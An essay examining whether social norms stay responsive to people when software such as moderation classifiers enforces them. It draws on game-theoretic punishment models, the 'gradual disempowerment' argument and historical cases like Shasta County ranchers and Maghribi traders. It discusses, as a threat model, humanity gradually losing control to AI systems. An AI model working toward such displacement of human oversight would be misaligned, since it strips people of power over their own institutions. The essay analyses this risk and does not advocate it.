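# Social norms sustained by human sanction when AI mediates enforcement

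## The claim that norms serve people because people enforce them

A social norm is a shared standard of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and to back with approval or disapproval. Queuing is one example. When somebody pushes in at a bus stop, the person behind may say that there is a queue, and the offender either goes to the back or stays and gets disapproving looks. Online services also have norms, such as those against insults, but software often enforces them. A classifier, a program trained on examples to sort items into categories, gives a new post a high score for abuse, and the service's software takes the post down, possibly before any other user has read it.

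The rebuke and the removal are both sanctions, meaning responses that punish a violation or reward compliance, from a frown to a ban. But the rebuke required somebody in the queue to mind enough to speak. According to one line of argument, norms serve human interests only because people have to enforce them, and a rule that nobody cares to enforce lapses. If that is right, handing enforcement to software removes something that kept norms responsive to the people who live under them.

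Peer punishment is sanctioning by ordinary members of the group, usually at some loss to themselves, as when someone who now has to wait longer objects to a queue-jumper. Third-party punishment is sanctioning by someone whom the violation did not harm, such as a person nearer the front of the queue. In central enforcement, one designated authority, human or automated, sanctions on behalf of the group, as a steward does by sending queue-jumpers to the back. Enforcement is automated when software detects the violation, decides the penalty, or does both. The removal of the post is therefore both central and automated.

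Most social scientists include sanctions in their concept of a norm. According to the encyclopedia entry *Norms*, many definitions share three components: a rule about behaviour, external rewards or punishments that enforce it, and a group whose members recognise the rule and feel entitled to enforce it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, goes further and defines norms by their sanctions. It calls a behaviour normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her account mainly on expectations instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises her view as being that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and to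 think it ought to be followed.

Whether deleting an insulting post upholds a social norm depends on how "social norm" is defined. On Bicchieri's account, software that deletes every insult at first produces only compliance with a company's rule. A social norm against insults exists once users expect each other not to post them.

### What enforcement costs the enforcer

Norms do their hardest work where each person would gain by breaking them. Economists study such situations with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains most if all contribute. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave four players 20 tokens each and had them decide, simultaneously and anonymously, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including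 the one who contributed it. If $g_i$ stands for the contribution of player $i$, her income is

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

A player gets back 0.4 of each token she contributes, so she loses 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth gives nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24, and the free rider, who kept her original 20, ends with 44. Whatever the others do, a player who cares only about her own tokens does best to give nothing, so four such players each end with 20 tokens instead of 32.

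Fehr and Gächter read the queue the same way. Everybody benefits from an orderly line, but each person would do even better by cutting in while the others wait. If everyone cuts in, the line becomes chaotic and nobody gets served earlier on average. Their opening example is the American petrol queues of 1979, where motorists came to blows with drivers who cut in, and somebody shot one of those drivers dead. Most enforcement is milder, but the episode shows that the enforcer takes a risk too.

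To study enforcement, Fehr and Gächter added a second stage in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to punish them. Each punishment point removes a tenth of the target's income from the first stage, and three points cost the punisher 4 tokens. If one contributor assigns three points to the lone free rider, her income falls from 44 to 30.8, which is less than the 32 she would have had by contributing. The punisher's income drops from 24 to 20. The other two contributors spend nothing but share in any cooperation that follows, which theorists call second-order free riding.

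Outside the laboratory, people who enforce a norm may lose time, feel embarrassed or strain a friendship. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) lists the responses open to an observer, which include doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender, avoiding them, informing an authority and even praising the act. It describes sanctioning as a choice, not an automatic reaction to a violation. The choice depends on factors such as how close the observer is to the offender, how serious the act was and whether somebody else has a better claim to intervene. Holding back can convey as much as a rebuke. If so, members of a group communicate something about its norms each time they let a violation pass, and a system that responds to every violation it finds cannot reproduce that.

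### From culture in general to norms in particular

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument behind this claim. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future to AI without a sudden takeover, because the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they depended on them. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Less visibly, the systems' reliance on human labour and thought also keeps them roughly in line with what people want. If machines come to supply that labour and thought, the reliance ends, and deliberate steering loses much of its leverage too.

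Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory to explain culture, a term they use broadly for beliefs, practices, values, art and media. Practices compete and spread, and until now every practice has needed human hosts. So a practice that helped its hosts, such as a craft technique or a way of settling disputes, often spread further because the communities that had it did well. The damage from a very harmful practice was limited, since communities that carried it tended to fail in competition with others. Kulveit and colleagues call this a kind of guardrail, though a far from perfect one, since many ideologies have sustained themselves for a long time at people's expense. They argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every role it plays in cultural evolution. If a harmful practice could persist without human hosts, harming people would no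 longer limit its spread in this way.

The gradual disempowerment argument barely addresses norm enforcement. The culture chapter mentions content moderation (deciding which posts and accounts an online service removes, restricts or leaves up) only in passing, in a list with education and critical discourse of ways people deliberately steer culture. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a later elaboration, describes AI displacing people as makers of culture, selectors of what spreads, and partners in conversation, but does not treat enforcement separately. The argument about norm enforcement therefore extends the original, and it could fail even if the original holds.

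The extension also relies on a different mechanism. In the culture chapter, harmful practices disappear when whole communities fail, which is slow and brutal. A norm can lapse without the community failing if people stop enforcing it. The chapter on states has a closer parallel. Kulveit and colleagues point out there that officials apply the law with discretion and that members of the security forces can refuse orders. A neighbour who decides to overlook a violation has the same kind of power on a smaller scale.

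### Four links that evidence can test

As a claim about norms, the argument runs through four links:

1. Enforcing a norm costs people something, so they choose what to enforce.
2. Norms with little support therefore lapse.
3. Automated enforcement does not lapse in this way.
4. The norms then follow the objectives of whoever designs and pays for the system.

People's choices about what to enforce protect their interests only if the choices reflect those interests. Anger at a queue-jumper probably does, but people also sanction others out of spite or to look upright, and Leibo and colleagues note that a group's sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. Some norms may hardly need outside enforcement. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb their society's norms from infancy, and that where this succeeds, guilt and shame are enough to make them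 comply and external sanctions play no role. To the extent he was right, automating sanctions would change little.

The argument's most vulnerable step seems to be that norms lapse when support for them is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many inefficient or even widely unpopular norms persist, including norms that discriminate against women and minorities. Bicchieri's example is corruption, which can persist even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse. Such norms survive partly because people act on what they believe others think. Each member of a group may privately dislike a rule but keep following and enforcing it because they suppose the rest approve, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. People then decide whether to speak up based on how much support they think the rule has, even though its actual support is low.

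The claim is believable only in a weaker form. Human enforcement allows an unwanted norm to disappear once enough people notice that others have stopped caring about it, but it doesn't guarantee that this will happen soon. A norm that survives because its enforcers value it may also serve them well but serve the people they sanction badly. Comparing automated enforcement with an idealised village, where everyone has equal standing to rebuke everyone else, would therefore make human enforcement look better than it is.

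When software enforces a norm, sanctions no longer depend on people caring about it. Once a classifier is running, checking one more post costs very little, and nobody has to be annoyed enough to act. Engineers can retrain the model, and companies can drop the rule or cut the budget, but because the operator makes these decisions, a rule can stay in force long after users have lost interest in it. Users can still complain, disguise their wording to get past a filter, or leave, though how much this achieves is an empirical question.

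Whose objectives norms serve depends on who can change them. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon has argued that social norms are a difficult way to regulate behavior because nobody can simply amend one, as a legislature can amend a law. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that a convention shifts only when enough people change together. An operator with automated enforcement, unlike an ordinary member, can move the score at which posts are removed and change what people get away with the same day. This may not be bad for users, since a service that loses money when they leave has some reason to enforce the norms they want. But the service may also want to please advertisers or avoid fines, and these aims can conflict with users' wishes.

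Kulveit and colleagues measure a system's alignment with people by how well it satisfies their preferences, but they concede that culture shapes those preferences. Sahoo adds that cultural drift can go unnoticed because it changes the preferences by which people would have judged it. If years of automated moderation change what users find rude, their contentment could mean either that the system has learned their standards or that they have adopted its standards.

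### Where software enters

The links do not apply with equal force to every kind of software, because software can take four quite different roles in enforcement.

AI can detect violations. For example, a program flags a post for a moderator or reports that an employee logged on late. A person still decides how to respond, but her attention now goes to violations that nobody complained about, and they are harder for her to overlook.

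AI can decide penalties, which removes much more human discretion than using it only to detect violations. Leibo and colleagues describe a human moderator who can respond with anything from a polite request to a ban, drawing on written rules, common sense, and knowledge of how the community dealt with earlier disruptions. A remark that suits a comedy forum may be out of place in a company's technical support forum. Software that sets penalties can take some of this into account, but only as far as its designers have enabled it to. The claim about norms applies most fully where one system both detects and penalises. This arrangement would cover more of Facebook and Instagram if Meta carries out the plan described in Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

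Software can also combine people's judgements. A reputation system turns many people's ratings of a seller or a driver into one score that others act on. People still do the judging, though leaving a rating takes each of them little effort, so what they care about still affects the sanction. The system's designers decide the rest, such as how much an old complaint counts and how low a score can fall before an account is closed.

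Finally, software can advise people on conduct. An AI assistant, a conversational system built on a large language model, may tell a user that her friend behaved badly or that she herself owes an apology. She can ignore the advice, and the assistant imposes no sanction, so she still has to make the phone call or end the friendship herself. The advice influences her before she acts, by affecting what she considers a violation and whether she thinks responding is worth the trouble.

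In practice, a system given one role in enforcement can take on another. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even where the system has no human understanding of its role. For example, software may officially only detect violations while a moderator decides the penalty. But if she must clear a flagged post every few seconds, and her employer counts each disagreement with the software against her, the software may in effect decide the penalty too.

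## Mathematical models of how punishment keeps a norm in place

Since the 1980s, theorists have modelled what happens to a norm as people stop sanctioning those who break it. Whether unwanted norms lapse depends on this. Theorists first had to explain why anyone sanctions at all when each person would do better to leave it to others (second-order free riding).

### Why it pays to let others punish

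The online tutorial *Model 11* rebuilds a well-known model of punishment with numbers small enough to check by hand. Four people each start with a payoff of 1, and cooperating reduces a person's payoff by 0.2. Two of them are punishers, who cooperate and also penalise anyone who doesn't. The third cooperates but never punishes, and the fourth, the defector, doesn't cooperate. Each punisher reduces the defector's payoff by 0.2 and their own by 0.05. The defector ends with 0.6, each punisher with 0.75, and the cooperator who didn't punish with 0.8.

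In general form, let $x$ be the share of punishers in the group, $d$ the share of defectors and $c$ the cost of cooperating, while $p$ and $k$ set how much punishment costs the target and the punisher. The payoffs are then roughly

$$\text{defector: } 1 - px \qquad \text{cooperator: } 1 - c \qquad \text{punisher: } 1 - c - kd$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$, defectors earn less than cooperators as long as punishers make up more than a quarter of the group. But whenever anyone defects, a punisher earns $kd$ less than a cooperator who never punishes. The model assumes that people tend to copy whoever is earning more, so punishers gradually give way to second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Once fewer than a quarter of the group punish, defectors earn the most and cooperation collapses.

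In this model, a norm can lapse even though everyone in the group would like to keep it. A lapse is therefore not a sign that people had stopped caring, contrary to the argument from human enforcement.

### Punishing those who don't punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed one way to sustain a norm when people have an incentive not to punish violators in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He simulated 20 players who differed in boldness (how readily they defect when somebody might see) and vengefulness (how likely they are to punish a defection they see). Players with higher scores left more copies of themselves in the next generation. Because punishing lowered a player's own score, vengefulness tended to fall, and boldness then rose. Axelrod next added a metanorm, a norm that requires people to punish violators, by letting players punish anyone they saw ignore a defection.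 Vengefulness now protected players from being punished themselves, and the norm took hold in the runs he reported, provided that the players were vengeful enough at the start.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, worked out mathematically what such punishment can sustain, and the bracket in their title contains the awkward part of the result. Take a group of $n$ members. Each act of compliance costs the member $c$ and changes what the group as a whole receives by $b$. Everyone shares that change equally, so $b/n$ comes back to the member herself. Each of the other $n-1$ members takes $p$ from anybody who breaks the norm. A member who stops complying saves $c - b/n$ and loses $(n-1)p$, so she keeps complying as long as

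$$(n-1)\,p > c - \frac{b}{n}$$

The norm's effect on the group enters this condition only through her own share, which is tiny in a large group, and $b$ need not be positive. Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, derive a closely related condition and also conclude that punishment can stabilise a behaviour whatever its benefits.

Punishment can sustain a norm that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose ten people each lose 4 by complying with a norm, and each act of compliance also takes 2 from everyone in the group, including the person who complies. When all ten comply, each person is 24 worse off than if the norm did not exist. Someone who stops complying saves 6, but if each of the other nine then takes 1 from her as punishment, she loses 9, so she complies.

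In Boyd and Richerson's model, group members punish both those who break a norm and those who fail to punish violators. Someone who overlooks a violation avoids the small effort of one sanction but risks sanctions from the rest of the group. Since nearly everyone complies, the only violations left are mistakes, so being ready to punish them takes very little effort. Each member therefore does best to comply and to sanction, whether or not anyone approves of the norm. The same incentives would sustain a rule about sharing food, a dress code or a blood feud.

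This seriously weakens the second step in the argument, that norms with little support lapse. Such a norm lapses if people who dislike it can safely stop enforcing it, but their dislike isn't enough to end it if the group also punishes people who don't enforce it.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, questioned whether anyone punishes people who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end, and wrote that the infinite version "seems like a mathematical trick". Their model has a finite number of levels of punishment and adds a slight tendency to copy the majority. The advantage of shirking shrinks at each level because occasions to punish become rarer. Someone has to break the norm before there is a violator to punish, and someone else has to let that violator off before there is a non-punisher to punish. At some level the advantage is so small that even weak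 conformity outweighs it. Punishment at that level then sustains punishment at the level below, and so on down to compliance with the norm.

Henrich and Boyd also give the weight conformity needs, relative to copying the successful, when there is a single level of punishment. This weight is roughly the error rate multiplied by the punisher's loss and divided by the target's loss. If people make mistakes one time in fifty, and the punisher loses a quarter of what the target loses, a weight of half a percent is enough. Without punishment, conformity would have to outweigh copying the successful altogether. But conformity, like punishment, can sustain a norm regardless of its content, so including it makes the model more believable without making the norms any better. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) likewise found, in a separate model, that norms can be stable even when they lower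 the payoffs of both the individual and the group.

### Competition between groups

Noblit and Hadfield point out that human groups mostly have norms that suit their circumstances, even where members can't explain what a practice is good for. These models alone can't explain this, because they imply that good norms are a matter of luck. Something else must favour useful norms over harmful ones.

For Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, that something is competition between groups. Theirs is the model that the tutorial rebuilds. It starts with 128 groups, one made up entirely of punishers and the rest entirely of defectors. From time to time two groups enter a contest. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their shares of defectors, the first group wins with probability

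$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}$$

and the losing group takes on the winner's mix of behaviours. The punishers therefore win their first contest for certain if they still have no defectors and meet a group that has nothing else.

Second-order free riders still do better than punishers inside a group, but their advantage, $kd$, shrinks as defectors become rare. In a group of four where the only defections are mistakes, at a rate of 2%, it is about 0.003, whereas a cooperator is 0.2 worse off than an unpunished defector however many defectors there are. Free riding therefore reduces punishment so slowly that occasional contests between groups can restore it, even though a group enters one only about once in 67 rounds. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people were more willing to punish defectors when their group was competing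 with another, which fits one part of the model.

Competition between groups can remove a harmful norm. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this slow and brutal mechanism for culture in general. It selects for norms that help a group win, even if they may badly harm its members. A norm of dying for the group, for example, wins wars. The tutorial mentions a milder version in which successful societies attract migrants. Online services face similar competition when they lose users to a rival, and this could keep automated rules in check as well as human ones, if users can really leave.

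Reform from within is much harder in these models. Someone who adopts a better norm breaks the existing one, and everybody else punishes her for it. Noblit and Hadfield cite earlier work by Panchanathan and Boyd in which a new norm can't spread even though every member would prefer it. In their own model, a norm can change from within if conflict with a single reformer harms a person more than conflict with the rest of the group combined. These changes benefit the group only if the reformer's power comes from the norm she adopts. Noblit and Hadfield call their assumptions "highly restrictive". The operator of an automated system often has the power to out-punish everybody else, but that power comes from owning the system, whichever norm it backs, so the model gives no reason to expect its changes to help users.

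### Enforcing a norm that few people want

People may also enforce a norm they dislike in order to seem sincere. The sociologists Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy modelled this in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005). In their simulation, a few agents truly believe in a norm and the great majority oppose it. Whether each agent complies, and whether it presses others to comply, depends partly on pressure from the agents around it. An opponent under enough pressure may do both, since pressing others makes its own compliance look genuine.

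A few believers never set off a cascade when every agent could observe every other, because agents could see that most of the population opposed the norm. When agents responded only to their immediate neighbours, a cluster of believers could get the agents around it to enforce the norm, and enforcement then spread until most of the population was upholding a norm it opposed. Adding ties between distant agents made such cascades less likely.

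The result suggests that automated enforcement has two opposite effects. If software does the sanctioning, people have less need to rebuke others for show. But neighbours who rebuke each other can stop, and others may notice the change. When a service removes every dissenting post, users lose one way of learning how many of them disagree with the rule.

### Groups that appoint an authority

A group can pay an authority to punish instead of relying on members to punish each other, but some members will still cooperate without paying. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Christian Hilbe and colleagues, 2013) examined this problem with a model and an experiment. Players chose between an authority that punished only free riders and one that also punished people who cooperated but didn't pay for enforcement. They tended towards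 the lenient authority when they could move freely between the two communities, but when they had to vote once and accept the majority's decision, they preferred the strict one and ended up better off.

Central enforcement can therefore reflect what members want, and may do so better than their moment-to-moment choices. But the players had voted for the enforcement that bound them, and users get no comparable vote when a company installs a classifier without asking them.

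Strict authorities also have drawbacks. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, punishing cooperators who didn't contribute to enforcement made cooperation steadier, but average earnings were about €0.51 a round, compared with as much as €0.79 under peer punishment. In the experiment in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, an authority funded by its members and short of money secured cooperation only if it punished people who withheld their support before it punished free riders.

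In the model in *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, groups settle on a level of punishment, and the members selected to punish must then carry it out, even at a loss to themselves. The paper's discussion acknowledges that this sidesteps second-order free riding, in which people leave the punishing to others. The assumption is doubtful for human officials, who can look away, but it fits a software classifier fairly well, so automated enforcement avoids much of the free-riding problem.

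### Ten people and a machine

Another invented example, which comes from no published model, puts human and automated enforcement side by side. A group has ten members. Complying with its norm costs each of them 4, and each sanction costs its target 1. If $q$ is the share of members willing to sanction, someone who breaks the norm can expect to lose $9q$. The norm holds only if

$$9q \geq 4$$

so $q$ must be at least about 0.44, or four of the nine others. At $q = 0.3$ a violator expects to lose 2.7 and saves 4, and the norm lapses.

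If the group adds an automated enforcer that catches 90% of violations and imposes a fine of 5 for each one it catches, the expected fine is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, which is more than 4. The norm then holds even at $q = 0$, when no member would do anything to enforce it.

This example seems to capture the argument about automation in a simple form, but the arithmetic is the same under two very different explanations of $q = 0.3$. Seven members in ten may think the rule is pointless, and then the machine is sustaining a norm that should have disappeared. Or all ten may value the rule while seven leave the rebukes to others, in which case the machine has solved their problem of second-order free riding.

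If the machine also fines people who complied, complying becomes less attractive. When the false-alarm rate is above one in ten, a member who complies expects to lose more than the 4.5 she would lose by breaking the rule, and the norm lapses again.

The example leaves out exit and protest. A member who values belonging to the group at less than 4 will leave rather than comply, and an operator that earns money from members has reason to care about losing them. Protest might persuade the operator to cut the fine, and a fine below about 4.44 would not sustain the norm.

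It also leaves out metanorms, under which members punish those who fail to sanction. This omission makes human enforcement look better than it is, because metanorms can raise $q$ to 1 in a group where nobody likes the rule. People can then sustain an unwanted norm as effectively as the machine. But if the ten members agree to stop sanctioning, a norm that rests on their sanctions ends that day, whereas to end a norm that the machine enforces, they have to persuade its operator. The second and third links therefore hold in this narrower form: automation takes away the members' power to end a norm by jointly refusing to enforce it.

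### Law that depends on ordinary enforcers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast have built a theory of law around that power to refuse. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes it. Most theories of norms are about why people comply, but theirs is about why ordinary people punish and how they come to punish the same things. They argue that people coordinate through a classification institution, which is any source that sorts acts into punishable and acceptable for the whole group, such as a court, a council of elders or common understanding. The punishment is often mild and consists of criticism, mockery or refusing to do business with someone.

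Suppose that a boycott hurts a dishonest trader only if most of his customers join. A customer who boycotts alone gives up a convenient supplier without hurting him, so she joins only if she expects others to. When a court publicly rules that the trader cheated, each customer knows that the others have heard the ruling too. But the ruling works only while people keep acting on it. If the court's decisions become erratic or favour its friends, customers lose their reason to support it, and once each expects the others to drop out, the boycotts stop. Hadfield and Weingast derive features associated with the rule of law from this dependence, including clarity, stability, generality and neutrality, because an authority without its own police needs these features to keep people enforcing its rulings.

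The essay argues, following the economist Kaushik Basu, that even in modern states with police, central enforcement depends on people, because nothing happens if officers won't arrest and judges won't rule. Automation reduces the number of people whose refusal would matter. A service that uses software to classify and remove posts still needs engineers and managers, but it doesn't need its users to shun anybody. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, it therefore loses a practical reason to be clear and even-handed. Their theory doesn't rule out other reasons, which courts, regulators and competitors may supply.

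### Artificial agents that learn norms

Hadfield proposes giving AI what she calls normative competence, which the Knight essay defines as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. Suppose an AI purchasing agent that chooses suppliers for a retailer learns that many people on social media accuse one supplier of not paying taxes. Its instructions cover price and quality but not accusations like this. The essay argues that no set of instructions could cover every such case, so the agent has to predict how the community's institutions would classify the conduct and how people would respond, and use those predictions to choose a supplier.

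The essay also calls for such agents to do some of the punishing, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that flouts the law. If people increasingly trade with machines that never refuse, they have less reason to behave well. This is a fair point, and it complicates the case for keeping sanctioning purely human. But the essay says that people watch one another's sanctions to judge whether a norm still has support, and sanctions by AI agents would make that evidence less clear. Agents that learn from sanctions could also end up learning largely from each other, and they would adopt an unpopular norm as readily as a popular one. The essay proposes that the agents consult classifications from institutions that people control, so the outcome would depend heavily on how well those institutions worked.

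In the models above, people choose by weighing payoffs or copying those who earn more. Leibo and colleagues, who also define norms in terms of sanctions, instead propose in their theory of appropriateness that people mostly complete a familiar pattern, asking in effect what a person like them does in a situation like this one. Approval and disapproval shape these patterns over time, so what counts as appropriate varies with context, can be quite arbitrary, and may change quickly once the pattern of sanctions changes. On this view, automated sanctions would both deter people and become part of the experience from which they learn what is normal.

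In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a 2022 paper by Raphael Köster and colleagues, simulated agents learned by trial and error to forage for berries, including one kind whose poison acted after a delay. They were better at learning to avoid it when eating it was taboo and others could punish them for it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry raised the group's returns further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules while they were learning. But the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing violators, so the simulation doesn't test second-order free riding, in which agents follow a norm but leave the punishing to others.

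Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used language models instead. Pairs of agents each picked a name from a list and scored if they matched. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet a shared name emerged across the population without central direction. Some populations leaned towards particular names even when the individual models showed no such preference, and a committed minority could overturn an established choice. These were conventions rather than norms in the full sense, since no agent disapproved of another. Testing each model separately would not have revealed which convention a group would adopt.

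### The objection that people fight back

None of these models can represent a strike or a political campaign. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. In his view, they include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that restrains it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and provoke others to organise against them. Early choices lock some societies into paths that others never take, and the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently. Jedlička expects serious conflict before any smooth loss of power, citing the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the Hollywood writers who fought for limits on AI in 2023.

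The criticism is partly right when applied to norms. In the ten-person example, the norm holds at $q = 0$ only because the members never organise. But not all of Jedlička's mechanisms favour people. Lock-in would make an automated system harder to remove once a service had built its staffing and budgets around it. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he doesn't estimate how strong any of his mechanisms are. It may also be hard to build a movement against automated enforcement, because it affects people one deleted comment or docked rating at a time. His critique widens the range of plausible outcomes but gives little reason to think the bad ones are unlikely.

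### What a model can settle

Boyd and Richerson's model is a counterexample to the idea that a norm nobody wants must lapse. It doesn't show how common such norms are, which depends on how often people really punish those who let a violation pass, and on how much of a burden punishing is for them. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* notes critics who say that costly punishment by third parties is rare in small-scale societies, along with field research in which people reduce the burden by acting together. If several people can confront an offender with almost no burden on each, second-order free riding matters less than the models suggest.

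Simulation results can also depend on details that nobody intended to matter. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's simulation in 2005 and could reverse his results by running it longer or by slightly changing some of its settings.

Several of these models also produce the same outcome, steady compliance. People may comply because they value the norm, fear each other, copy the majority, or are fined by a machine. Observing a stable norm isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Researchers have to change one condition and hold the rest constant, for example by removing the sanctions and seeing whether people still comply.

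## The historical record of enforcement moving from neighbours to officials

Historians can describe communities that enforced their own norms and examine what changed when paid officials took over much of the enforcement, though they can't hold everything else constant. If norms serve people because people enforce them, this transfer should have made norms less responsive to people long before computers.

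### Punishment by neighbours, parishes and guilds

In early modern Europe, a widower who married a much younger woman might hear a crowd beating pots and pans under his window. The French called this a charivari, and the English version was rough music. Crowds also commonly targeted adulterers and wives who beat their husbands. Young unmarried men did much of the shaming, without holding any hearing first, and in parts of France they belonged to youth groups that claimed it as a right. They gave up an evening and ran some risk, since targets occasionally fired into the crowd. The couple could usually buy the crowd off with drinking money, but if they refused, the noise might go on for several nights.

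The norm against older men marrying young women hardly served the couple, but it served the young men who enforced it, because each such marriage left one fewer potential bride for them. The Catholic Church allowed widowed people to remarry, and its synods condemned charivaris.

English church courts tried people for adultery, slander and staying away from church, but they depended on neighbours at nearly every stage. Judges learned of many offences from churchwardens, ordinary parishioners who served for about a year and then had to go on living beside the people they had reported. Until the mid-seventeenth century, an accused woman could clear herself by swearing her innocence and bringing a set number of neighbours to swear that they believed her, which favoured people who were well liked, whether or not they were innocent. Someone found guilty might have to confess before the congregation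 in a white sheet, and the parish was then supposed to take them back.

Craft guilds policed their own members. Senior masters inspected workshops, seized bad goods and fined the makers. Members' dues and fines helped to pay for the inspections. An accused master could argue his case before the guild's officers and, in many towns, appeal to the magistrates. But the officers also competed with him, and guilds used the same powers against outsiders and women who practised the trade without being members.

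### Boycotts among merchants

In the eleventh century, the Jewish merchants whom historians call the Maghribi traders shipped goods across the Muslim Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. The traders couldn't watch these agents, so an agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. According to *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012), agents stayed honest because a man who cheated one trader stood to lose the business of the whole group.

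The model behind this account explains why second-order free riding need not undo such a boycott, even though a merchant whom the agent never cheated gives up a useful contact by joining. An agent stays honest only if the work he would lose by cheating is worth more to him than what he could steal. A known cheat expects little future work from anyone, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore saves money by hiring somebody else, whether or not he cares about the victim.

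Greif describes the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Abūn defended himself by letter, cursing whoever had passed on the accusation from hearsay and complaining that nobody had suffered such repudiation. He cleared his name, but a historian whom Greif quotes found that he had little success keeping or extending his network afterwards.

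Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that no example shows such a coalition existed. In their view, the traders enforced agreements through the courts, and some also belonged to a looser network of trusted associates. Part of the dispute over Abūn is about the word *majlis*, which a translator rendered as "court" and Greif reads as any hall where people gathered. Greif replies that he never denied the traders used courts. By his count, the works his critics cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and no actual dispute in a Muslim one. *Making Reputation Work* (2011), which re-examines the same merchants, accepts much of the criticism of Greif. The safest reading is probably that reputation mattered a good deal and had some backing from the courts.

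### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Ellickson (1986), a legal scholar, interviewed 73 people, most of them in 1982, about what happened in rural Shasta County, California, when cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land. All 28 local landowners he interviewed had had somebody else's animals on their property. The law made owners pay for damage their cattle did in "closed range", but usually not in "open range" unless the cattle had broken through a proper fence. The landowners mostly knew which kind they lived in, but it made no difference to how they settled disputes. Nearly all believed that an owner should keep his cattle off other people's grass, whatever the law said.

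Owners usually faced no sanction for a single stray. The victim telephoned the owner, who fetched the animal, apologised and said thank you. Ranchers often fed a neighbour's animal for weeks or months without charging for it, though the feed cost perhaps $10 to $100. They kept a rough mental account of everything neighbours did for each other, from fence repairs to water supply, so a man whose cattle strayed too often could make up for it with other favours. When Frank Ellis's cattle ate six or seven tons of Larry Brennan's hay, worth $300 to $500, Ellis offered him hay from his own barn. Brennan declined because he thought he shouldn't have stacked the hay without a fence, and because he preferred having Ellis in his debt.

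If an owner let the account run too far out of balance, people gossiped about him. One resident used gossip against a rancher who had been rude when collecting his strays, and got an apology. If gossip failed, harsher sanctions followed. Two landowners admitted driving cattle to a place where the owner would have trouble retrieving them. Six volunteered that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and Ellickson learned the names of two people who had shot one, which is a crime in California. In most years nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over straying livestock, and ranchers regarded going to a lawyer as a failure of neighbourliness.

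This system worked on people who cared what their neighbours thought, and Ellis didn't. Gossip and a complaint to the cattlemen's association had no effect on him. His neighbours eventually turned to the law, with a petition to close the range and a lawsuit that he settled for $400, including legal fees. Officials also had more influence than the scarcity of lawsuits suggests, since county supervisors warned ranchers that they might close the range if strays kept causing trouble. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book, points to passages where he seems to accept that law affects informal order.

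### Paid officials and written rules

Before 1829, night watchmen and parish constables were largely responsible for keeping order in London. Many constables were householders who served unpaid for a year or hired a substitute. A victim of theft often had to find the thief and bring the prosecution himself. In 1829 the home secretary, Robert Peel, established the Metropolitan Police, which put full-time, uniformed officers on the streets. From 1856 Parliament required police forces throughout England and Wales.

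Police took over work that had been burdensome and dangerous for neighbours. They also enforced rules that many working-class people didn't agree with, such as bans on street gambling. But neighbours kept an important part of the work, because officers learned of most crimes only when somebody chose to report them.

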